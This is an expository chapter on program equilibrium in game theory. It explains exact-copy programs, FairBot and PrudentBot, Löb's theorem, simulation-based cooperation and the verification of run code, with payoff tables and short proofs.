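A program game starts from an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, without having seen the other players' programs. Each program then reads the source code of the others and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs for those actions in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

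Let *p*(*q*) be the action that program *p* outputs after reading program *q*. If player 1 submits *p* and player 2 submits *q*, player 1's payoff is

*U*<sub>1</sub>(*p*, *q*) = *u*<sub>1</sub>(*p*(*q*), *q*(*p*)),

where *u*<sub>1</sub> is player 1's payoff in the original game. The pair is a program equilibrium if *U*<sub>1</sub>(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*<sub>1</sub>(*p*′, *q*) for every program *p*′ that player 1 could submit, and the same holds for player 2. If player 1 switches programs, its own action may change, but so may player 2's, because *q* now reads a different text. In the original game, a player can change only its own action.

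Every program must eventually output an action, whatever it reads. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, guarantees this by using a simple language without loops. The requirement excludes some promises that sound reasonable. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, imagine two shops that each advertise televisions for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both ads. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to do whatever the other does, their promises don't determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. A program avoids this circularity if it responds to the other program's text, which is fixed before either program runs.

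Duclaux and colleagues also let players submit programs that ignore what they read and always take the same action. Any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes is therefore a program equilibrium too. For example, no program gets more than 1 against a program that always defects, so two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, even though readable code makes cooperation possible.

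### The program that cooperates with its copies

The idea grew out of a 1966 argument by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport that two fully rational players in the same situation will reason the same way and make the same choice, so each should cooperate. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) replaced the people with programs so that he could examine this argument without getting into questions about free will and backwards causation. He borrowed an idea from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. (A Gödel number encodes a text, such as a program, as a single number.) LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Binmore himself thought it was irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

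Howard's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. It recognizes copies of itself by quining. Howard printed a 37-line version in BASIC. Just before publication, he discovered that R. P. McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished paper from 1984. Tennenholtz reached it again in 2004, introduced the term "program equilibrium" and extended the idea to other games. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

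The table shows what the program in each row gets, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier:

| | Against the exact-copy program | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If both players submit the exact-copy program, the texts match and both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program finds a mismatch and defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so switching lowers their payoff by at least 2. They can't get the 5 for exploiting a cooperator, because the exact-copy program cooperates only with its own copy, which also cooperates. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, the exact-copy program exploits unconditional cooperators.

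Howard also imagines a tournament with five exact-copy programs and five unconditional defectors, in which each program plays every other once. With the payoffs in the table, each exact-copy program gets 4 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 17, while each defector gets 9. A single exact-copy program among defectors would do no better than the defectors, so it needs other copies of itself to gain an advantage, just as Gauthier's constrained maximizers needed others like themselves.

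### The folk theorem

The same trick works in other games. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and give each player at least its security level. Payoffs are feasible here if the players could get them by each choosing an action independently, possibly at random.

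The proof for two players is short. Suppose they want to play an agreed pair of actions that gives each at least its security level. In a two-player game, each side has some action, possibly a random one, that prevents the other from getting more than its security level. Both players submit this program:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, play my part of the agreement. Otherwise, play the action that holds the other player to its security level.

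The program knows which player it is acting for, so a single text can do different things for the two players.

1. If both submit this program, the texts match, and both get what the agreement gives them.
2. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program finds a mismatch and plays the punishing action. Player 1 then gets at most its security level.
3. The agreement already gave player 1 at least that much, so it gains nothing by switching. The same reasoning applies to player 2.

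Conversely, every program equilibrium gives each player at least its security level. Suppose a pair of programs gives player 1 less. Player 1 could do better by submitting a program that ignores the other's code and plays a strategy that guarantees its security level, so the original pair isn't an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs can enforce the lopsided contract from earlier, in which one player always cooperates while the other defects on the toss of a coin. The players get 1.5 and 4 respectively, both above the security level of 1. In Chicken, the drivers can now agree that both will swerve, an agreement that failed before because either driver could gain by daring. If a driver submits a different program, the other driver's program dares, so the first driver gets at most −1 instead of −0.5.

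Tennenholtz notes the similarity to the folk theorems for repeated games, in which players also enforce agreements by threatening to punish anyone who breaks them. With programs, the game doesn't have to be repeated, because the punishment happens in the same round as the deviation. The threat is also easier to believe, because a program that finds a mismatch dares even if this causes a crash, while a driver who has promised to dare against a cheater might lose their nerve.

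With more than two players, Tennenholtz's program contains a punishment for each possible deviator. It checks the others' programs in order and punishes the first player whose text doesn't match. This deters any one player from switching programs alone, but not necessarily a group that switches together.

### Tossing a coin together

Some punishments have to be unpredictable. Suppose you win 1 if you name the same side of a coin as your opponent, and 0 otherwise. Your opponent can hold you to an average of ½ by choosing at random. But if the opponent's program always chose heads, your program could read this and win every time. A punishing program therefore needs to draw random numbers while it runs, as Tennenholtz's programs do, so that your program can read the probabilities but not the result.

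However, two programs that draw their random numbers separately can't coordinate their choices. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market:

| | Other enters | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Stay out | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each firm's security level is 1, because entering guarantees at least that much. If they could toss one fair coin to decide which of them enters, each would have an expected payoff of 5. If they randomize separately but with the same probability, they do best by each entering with probability 5/9, which gives each an expected payoff of about 2.78. Both enter 31% of the time and both stay out 20% of the time, so about half the time neither gets 10.

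In a 2010 article, Kalai and colleagues closed this gap with what they call a jointly controlled lottery. Each firm submits a description of the lottery it wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, a rule fixed in advance adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and uses the remainder to pick the outcome. For example, the firms might agree that the first firm enters if the remainder is below 0.5 and the second enters otherwise. If they submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so the first firm enters.

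Neither firm can rig the result. If one firm picks its number at random, with every value equally likely, then every remainder is equally likely too, whatever number the other firm picks. A firm that asks for a different lottery triggers the fallback actions, which the firms use to hold each other to their security levels.

This gives a stronger folk theorem for two players. It covers every average of the game's outcomes that gives each player at least its security level, including averages that require a shared lottery. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the difference in terms of who randomizes. Tennenholtz's programs randomize as they run, while in the model of Kalai and colleagues the designers randomize when they choose what to submit.

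The lottery fails if one firm sees the other's number before choosing its own, because it can then pick a number that makes it win. Kalai and colleagues suggest cryptography as one solution. A party can commit to a 0 by publishing the product of two large prime numbers, or to a 1 by publishing the product of three. Others can't easily tell which it chose until it reveals the factors, and by then it is too late to change the choice.

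Their model also lets a player refuse to commit and just play the original game. This makes the commitments voluntary in a fairly strong sense, because the other player's device has no access to the action that a player who refuses will take.

### Which agreements from behind the veil can code enforce?

The folk theorem shows when agents that know their positions can read each other's code to enforce an agreement that people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. They can do so if the agreement gives each agent at least its security level. An agent that got less would do better to submit different code.

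In the computing example without an outside option, both agents have a security level of 0, because each can leave the other with nothing by demanding all 100 units. Their programs can therefore enforce the 50/50 division that maximin selects by demanding 50 if the texts match and 100 if they don't. The agents hardly need to read each other's code here, because 50/50 is already an equilibrium of the demand game. Reading code matters more when an agent could gain by breaking the agreement, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

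If A can get 60 elsewhere, the 50/50 agreement fails the test. A can submit a program that demands everything. B's program responds by demanding everything too, the talks fail, and A takes its 60 instead of 50. B has no punishment that would make this unattractive. The most equal division the programs can enforce is 60/40, where A has nothing to gain by leaving. This is also the division maximin selected earlier from the agreements A would keep.

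The result changes with what B can do and with when the agents submit their programs:

| | Security levels | Can code enforce 50/50? |
|---|---|---|
| A has no outside option | 0 for A, 0 for B | Yes |
| A can get 60 elsewhere | 60 for A, 0 for B | No |
| A can get 60 elsewhere, but B can block it | 0 for A, 0 for B | Yes |
| A can get 60 elsewhere, and each agent has even odds of being A | 30 for each | Yes |

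In the third row, B's program can threaten to stop the other supplier from dealing with A. This threat secures the equal division that Rawls's parties might have chosen, but Rawls thought threats of this kind were irrelevant to justice. The theorem applies equally to unequal terms. In the first two rows, code can enforce a 100/0 division because B's security level is 0 and B can't get more than that by switching programs.

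The last row assumes that the agents submit their programs before learning their positions. Leaving is then worth an average of 30 to each agent, which is less than the 50 they get by sharing. The two farmers from earlier are in the same situation. Before the forecast comes out, they can submit matching programs that read the forecast and share the surviving crop. Once it is out, the lucky farmer would submit a program that keeps everything.

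So readable code can replace the court that would make the lucky farmer pay, but only if the farmers have made an agreement for it to enforce. An updateless farmer might still submit the sharing program after the forecast, but it would do so because of how it makes decisions, not because the other side can read its code.

Even where an agreement passes the test, something has to ensure that each player runs the code it has shown and acts on the output. Tennenholtz says that the computer running the programs needn't have any authority over what the players do afterwards. But if A could submit the agreed program and then ignore its output, B would learn nothing useful by reading it. Rawls relies on a sense of justice to make people keep their agreements, while a program game assumes that the players do what their programs output.

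### Why ordinary decision theory is enough

Rapoport's argument meets the same objection as cooperating with an exact copy, that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Program equilibrium avoids this objection because each program reads the other, so submitting a different program causes the other player's program to act differently. A player who cares only about consequences therefore has reason to submit the exact-copy program, which yields 3, while anything else yields at most 1.

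Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive toward tough ones. If the husband replaces his flexible lawyer with a tough one, his wife's flexible lawyer notices and becomes aggressive too. He can see that the switch would hurt him without believing that he and his wife think alike.

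This works because the players choose their programs before the programs run. The exact-copy program only compares two texts, so it can't reconsider. But an agent that stopped to reconsider while running would face the same disputed choice as the two copies discussed earlier. The other side would already have read its code, and defecting couldn't change what the other side had read.

### One extra space

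The exact-copy program defects if the other program's text differs at all. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to his program would produce a new one that recognizes its own copies but defects against the original. The result would be a population of nearly identical programs that cooperate only within their own type, which he thought was "scarcely unknown in the real world". Oesterheld gives another example in his interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programs defect against each other even though their rules mean the same thing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other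 in Python.

The harm from a mismatch depends on the punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 1, the same as they would have got without readable code. In Chicken, each program responds to the mismatch by daring, so both drivers get −10, far below their security level of −1. In the computing example, both agents demand all 100 units and the talks fail. A player who deviates on purpose can guarantee itself at least its security level by choosing its new program well, but one who meant to keep the agreement and made a typing error can end up with less.

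If the players can talk beforehand, one of them can send the other a program to submit. But this program has to contain the terms of the agreement. If A proposes a program that divides the units 80/20 and B proposes one that divides them 50/50, they still have to bargain over which to use, because the folk theorem doesn't determine which.

Real negotiating programs also do other things, so their full texts are unlikely to match. Howard suggests comparing only the parts that the programs use for the game at hand. The comparison must also establish that the other program will use that part, because a program could include the right text and ignore it. Biologists discuss a similar weakness in the "green-beard effect", in which a gene gives its carriers both a visible label and a tendency to help others with the label. A mutant that has the label but doesn't help can exploit the rest. Oesterheld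 recalls an early tournament for programs in which many entrants searched their opponents' code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

Players could also write a list of acceptable programs into their code. Howard describes two different programs that cooperate with each other, though neither cooperates with its own copies, so cooperation doesn't require identical text. But LaVictoire and colleagues object that the designers would still have to anticipate each other's programs, and that a world of exact-copy programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. They design programs that try to prove what the other program will do. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation for the same purpose. With either method, differences in the programs' text no longer matter.

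## Programs that predict each other by proof or simulation

A program can predict its counterpart either by proving a theorem about the counterpart's code or by running it. If the counterpart is doing the same, each program seems to be left waiting for the other. Researchers have found ways to avoid this circularity for both methods.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

The best-known program that relies on proofs is FairBot. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give it the following rule. (LaVictoire and colleagues' paper is another version of the same work.)

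> If Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can refer to programs by their Gödel numbers. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other side will too, so nobody can exploit it as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. An unconditional defector gets 1 against FairBot, and an unconditional cooperator gets 3.

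When FairBot meets another FairBot, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule. Löb's theorem, which led an agent to take the $5 bill in an earlier example, determines which occurs. For any statement P in arithmetic, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then Peano arithmetic also proves P.

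Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this itself, because it follows from the two programs' code.
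4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev discovered this result. The theorem used in step 4 has a short proof. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a quine does: "If L is provable, then P is true." Suppose L is provable. Then Peano arithmetic also proves that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. We have assumed that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. We have now shown that if L is provable, then P is true, which is L itself. This proves L, so L is provable and P follows.

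If both players submit FairBot, neither gains by switching, since the most anyone can get against FairBot is 3. The two programs can have different texts, be written in different programming languages, and even use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent and another that assumes it isn't. The two still cooperate, because both can prove what they need in Peano arithmetic.

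Similar programs could enforce a division of the computing time. A's program might demand 60 units if it can prove that B's program demands 40, and all 100 otherwise. B's program might demand 40 if it can prove that A's program demands 60, and all 100 otherwise. By the same argument, they reach the 60/40 split, but only because both designers wrote their programs around that split.

### PrudentBot

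FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of this. It cooperates if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test. The program in each row gets:

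| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These are the payoffs that Danielson's conditional and reciprocal cooperators got in similar matches.

PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for its second test. To prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, it has to show that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So PrudentBot runs the second test in a stronger system, PA+1, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

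PrudentBot checks how its counterpart would treat some third program. Any program of this type needs such a check if it is to cooperate with FairBot and exploit unconditional cooperators. A program that checks only whether it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate with it finds a proof in both cases, so it has to treat them the same way.

Barasz and colleagues think it is right to exploit an unconditional cooperator. They give the example of someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus could mutate and put the patient in the hospital, but it reliably doesn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but it shows that a program's designer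 has to decide which things in the world count as players.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. If two programs of this proof-based type ever act differently against another program of the type, some other program cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues think such spiteful programs are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of the best program that takes this unlikelihood into account.

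### Searches that have to stop

No program can determine in general whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot as defined so far isn't really a program. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that can be run because it limits its search. It checks every proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program cooperates.

Two DupocBots cooperate despite this limit if *k* is large enough. The limit seems to rule this out, because DupocBot would have to prove that its copy will find a proof that DupocBot will find a proof, and so on, and an endless proof can't fit into *k* characters. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that both would defect.

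Two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. Andrew Critch proved the theorem behind this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose the proof system can show that, for every large enough *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f*(*k*) grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of *k*, the system can prove *p*(*k*) for every large enough *k*. For two DupocBots, *p*(*k*) is the statement that they cooperate, and *f*(*k*) is *k*, which grows faster than its logarithm. The proof avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself, as L does above. The two programs can also have different limits, as long as both are large enough.

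A proof that the counterpart will probably cooperate can also be enough. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two of these programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 98% if *q* is 99%.

The limit matters more when a program has to prove that another program's search will fail. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to bounded programs with suitable limits, but Critch and colleagues were not sure that existing logic was enough to show this. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program that defects if its counterpart's text exactly matches that of a particular other program, and cooperates otherwise. It searches for a proof that the texts match, finds none against DupocBot, and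 so cooperates. To predict this, DupocBot must prove, in at most *k* symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols finds nothing. Whether it can do so depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof a formal system needs to show that it contains no short contradiction, so nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates here. PrudentBot's second test raises the same problem, which makes its advantage over FairBot less certain for programs that could actually run.

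### FairBot's mirror image

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that the other program defects. It therefore never exploits another program, but other programs can exploit it. If *k* is only 10, for instance, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than 10 characters.

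Two CupodBots defect against each other for large *k*, even though CupodBot seems more cooperative than DupocBot. The proof is the same as for two DupocBots, with the two actions swapped. By Löb's theorem, a prediction comes true if the programs would do what it says on finding a proof of it, and each CupodBot defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect.

Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organizations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then become transparent to each other, each may conclude that the other will defect, and therefore defect itself, which makes both conclusions correct. So Critch and colleagues suggest that organizations adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will, before they reveal how they work. Two organizations with such policies could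 then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement could make itself true, although unlike a contract it would add no penalties. The suggestion relies on an analogy between organizations and programs, and real policies are seldom precise enough to prove theorems about.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but left the question open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in one program's code gives the other program, which suggested an argument from symmetry. However, the swap didn't extend to the proof system the programs use, so a statement and its swapped version might have had proofs of different lengths.

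Duclaux and colleagues later proved the conjecture for a proof system they designed to have the missing symmetry. It consists of Peano arithmetic and two extra symbols, one for each action. An additional axiom states that one of the symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which is which. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives a proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length.
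2. So if DupocBot's search succeeds, CupodBot's mirror-image search succeeds too, and if one fails, so does the other.
3. The two programs respond to the result in opposite ways, so one of them cooperates and the other defects.
4. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would need a proof of the false statement that CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot therefore defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0, whatever the value of *k*. CupodBot can't prove within its limit that DupocBot defects.

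Arguments like this are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and otherwise cooperates. They set its match against an unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the program actually defects. Since the cooperator never defects, the quoted sentence is true exactly when the program itself defects. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent with the $5 bill goes wrong in the same way.

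To guard against such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The result is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. AI models wrote most of it, which doesn't affect its reliability, since Lean checks the proofs in the same way whoever wrote them. Every match between two programs in their collection now has either a proved outcome or a precise statement of what the outcome depends on. (The rest of their paper deals with programs that know only part of each other's code.)

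### Simulation with a way to stop

A program can also simulate its counterpart's code and copy its action. This works unless the counterpart does the same, in which case each simulation starts another and neither program finishes, as with Danielson's programs.

Oesterheld solved this problem with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against me and do what it does.

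When two grounded FairBots meet, each starts a chain of runs, and every run has a chance ε of being the last. The probability that the chain ends at the *n*th run is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*−1</sup>ε, so its average length is 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, this is 20 runs, including the original one. The last run cooperates without simulating its opponent. The run before it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both programs cooperate.

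The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In the program, simulations take the place of previous rounds. Oesterheld shows that any strategy that depends only on the other player's last move can be turned into a program in the same way, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in other two-player games.

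The small chance of cooperating blindly gives defectors an opening. With the payoffs used earlier, an unconditional defector gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no more than the 3 it would get from cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. If it defects with a small probability *q*, each defection usually raises its payoff from 3 to 5, a gain of 2. The grounded FairBot defects in response with probability (1 − ε)*q*. But the simulation and the real game use separate random numbers, so the response usually comes when the other program is cooperating, and lowers that program's payoff by 3. Deterring occasional defection therefore requires 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), so ε can be at most 1/3. With ε = 0.4, for example, constant defection yields an average payoff of 2.6, but defecting one time in six yields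 about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 from constant cooperation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, sets the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 4 instead of 5, which makes the limit 2/3 for both constant and occasional defection.

Occasional cheating causes more trouble in some other games. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Ann has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can either keep everything or return $4. Suppose they agree that Ann will send the money and Bob will return $4. If Bob cheats with a small probability *q*, he gains $4 each time. If Ann's program simulates Bob's once, it catches him cheating with probability *q* and keeps the money, but Bob then loses only the $2 he would have made honestly, so cheating is still profitable. Ann can prevent this by simulating Bob's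 program twice, with different random numbers, and sending the money only if he is fair both times. She is then about twice as likely to catch him, which is just enough to remove his gain. This only works because Bob's program doesn't need to simulate hers. If each program always ran the other twice, the number of simulations could grow without end.

### Three or more players

The same problem arises with three players, because each program has two others to predict. If ε is below 1/2, each run starts more than one new run on average, so the tree of simulations tends to keep growing. With ε = 0.1, the probability that it ever stops is 1/9.

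Simulating one other player at random is sometimes enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each program can simulate another player at random and copy its move, because it doesn't matter who defected first. This isn't enough when the programs have to punish the right player, because a simulated player who defects may be cheating or may be punishing someone else for cheating.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it deletes that number and runs every program, including itself, on the remaining list. It also runs them on still shorter versions of the list to get their actions in earlier rounds. Since all the simulations read the same list, they stop when they reach the first number below ε. Many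 of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results can finish in a reasonable time. Without storage, the expected running time would be infinite for small ε, even though the program is certain to finish eventually.

The payoffs that such programs can enforce depend on whether the players share a list of random numbers, which a trusted third party might generate. If they do, simulation can enforce any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its security level, including payoffs that require a shared lottery. Cooper and colleagues prove this folk theorem for any number of players. A program that also has private random numbers could try to use them to make its defections unpredictable, but the other programs can detect that it has consulted them and punish it for doing so.

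If each player has only a private list, no such general theorem holds. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this with probability at most 3/4, but they use separate random numbers, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. The others could run off too, but the first pirate would still get about 10.66.

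Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that only simulates the others can make the pirates cooperate without a shared list. An exact-copy program could, since every pirate would see the same mismatch. Simulation works without a shared list if each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. It is still unknown which agreements simulation can enforce without one in other games.

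### Proof and simulation compared

Searching for a proof can be extremely slow. The programs that Critch and colleagues analyze try every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, so their running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A program could instead try promising proofs first. Two DupocBots that started with the known proof that they cooperate would finish almost immediately. But the proof has to fit the details of both programs, and it is harder to find the more the programs differ.

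Grounded FairBots are easier to write, but making them safer makes them slower. With ε = 0.01, an unconditional defector gets only 1.04, but two grounded FairBots need 100 runs each on average. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld agrees that most of this repetition is wasted. He suggests that a program could recognize another grounded FairBot, pick the length of the chain at random, and work out the result without carrying out the runs.

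Simulation has a clearer advantage when the other program is a large neural network. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do, but anyone with a copy can run it. Filan and Oesterheld both think of the proofs partly as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent. If that is right, FairBot may describe agents that never prove anything, but it isn't clear that anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

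Grounded FairBots cooperate with unconditional cooperators, as ordinary FairBots do. Oesterheld isn't sure this is a defect. Suppose an opponent picks a program at random from a series. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that seems to be playing against the unconditional cooperator may be inside a simulation that the second program is running to test it. Oesterheld would worry about this if an expert had written the opposing program, but not if a beginner had. This seems sensible, though it makes the right choice depend on who wrote the code as well as on what it does.

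It is also hard to exploit unconditional cooperators by simulation in a principled way. To test whether the other program would still cooperate if one's own program defected, one's own program would have to run the other against a version of itself that defects, and that version is a different program. PrudentBot's test has a similar weakness, since cooperating with an unconditional defector isn't the same as cooperating with PrudentBot when PrudentBot defects.

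Players don't have to agree on a method in advance. Oesterheld proves that FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot certainly cooperates too, either blindly or by copying FairBot. So a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the grounded FairBot cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

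PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the grounded FairBot, because it requires a proof that its counterpart defects against an unconditional defector, and the grounded FairBot cooperates with such a program with probability ε. If PrudentBot instead accepts a defection probability of at least *θ*, the two programs cooperate as long as *θ* is at most 1 − ε. If *θ* is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded FairBot usually does too. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of these programs.

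### What counts as robust

Papers in this area often describe their programs as robust, but Oesterheld told Filan that the term has no formal definition, even in his own paper *Robust program equilibrium*. The basic idea is that harmless differences between programs shouldn't destroy cooperation, but "harmless" is hard to define. When Oesterheld and his coauthors presented their later work on simulation at a conference, a game theorist found the lack of a formal definition strange.

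One natural proposal is that a program should treat two others alike if they behave alike. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot and PrudentBot do this, at least for programs that provably behave alike against every opponent. The exact-copy program doesn't. Filan points out that two exact-copy programs with different wording don't behave alike, because each cooperates only with its own text. So the proposal doesn't require a program to treat them alike, even though such a difference in wording was the original example of a harmless difference. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by letting programs refer to others only by running them, and only against the programs in the game or others that obey the same restriction.

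It is also unclear whether a program should cooperate fully, slightly less, or not at all with a counterpart that cooperates slightly less than it should, such as 95% of the time. The question becomes harder in games with several ways to cooperate, since a counterpart may offer a deal that only slightly favors itself. Oesterheld suggests that a program could keep cooperating to some extent while punishing the counterpart just enough to make offering such a deal unprofitable.

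## When code is read imperfectly

Program equilibrium assumes that each agent can read the other's entire program and knows that this program will run. It also leaves out anything an agent knows that its code doesn't reveal. Real agents will usually know less about each other. A company might show a customer its negotiating program but be unable to prove that it uses that program, or it might reveal only which firm wrote the program.

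### Is this the code that runs?

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. A shows B the exact-copy program but runs one that always defects. B's program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so A gets 5 instead of 3. If B has a chance *c* of discovering the switch in time to defect, A's expected payoff is 5(1 − *c*) + *c* = 5 − 4*c*, which is more than 3 when *c* is below ½. B's checks therefore have to catch at least half of all attempts to make switching unprofitable.

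When the agents are dividing 100 units, A may prefer to fake toughness. It could show B a program that demands 80 whatever happens, but run one that settles for 50 if B holds out. If B believes what it sees, it will settle for 20.

To rule this out, B needs to know that the text it read matches the program running on A's machine. B could compute a hash of the text (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and ask A's machine for the hash of the program it is running. Some processors can sign such a report with a key built into the chip, so B has to trust the chip's maker but not A. B also needs to know that A can't replace the program after the check and that A gives it true inputs, since a program given a false outside option will bargain as if that option were real. Something also has to carry out the programs' decision, such as an escrow agent that holds the 100 units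 and releases them as the two programs direct.

The agents could get most of this by having someone they both trust run the programs. That person's job would be easier than a court's, because they wouldn't have to understand the programs or judge what is fair. False inputs would still be a problem.

If A can swap programs without any risk of B noticing, reading the code is useless. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that takes any action it likes without changing what the other player sees. If both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria in which nobody randomizes produce only equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

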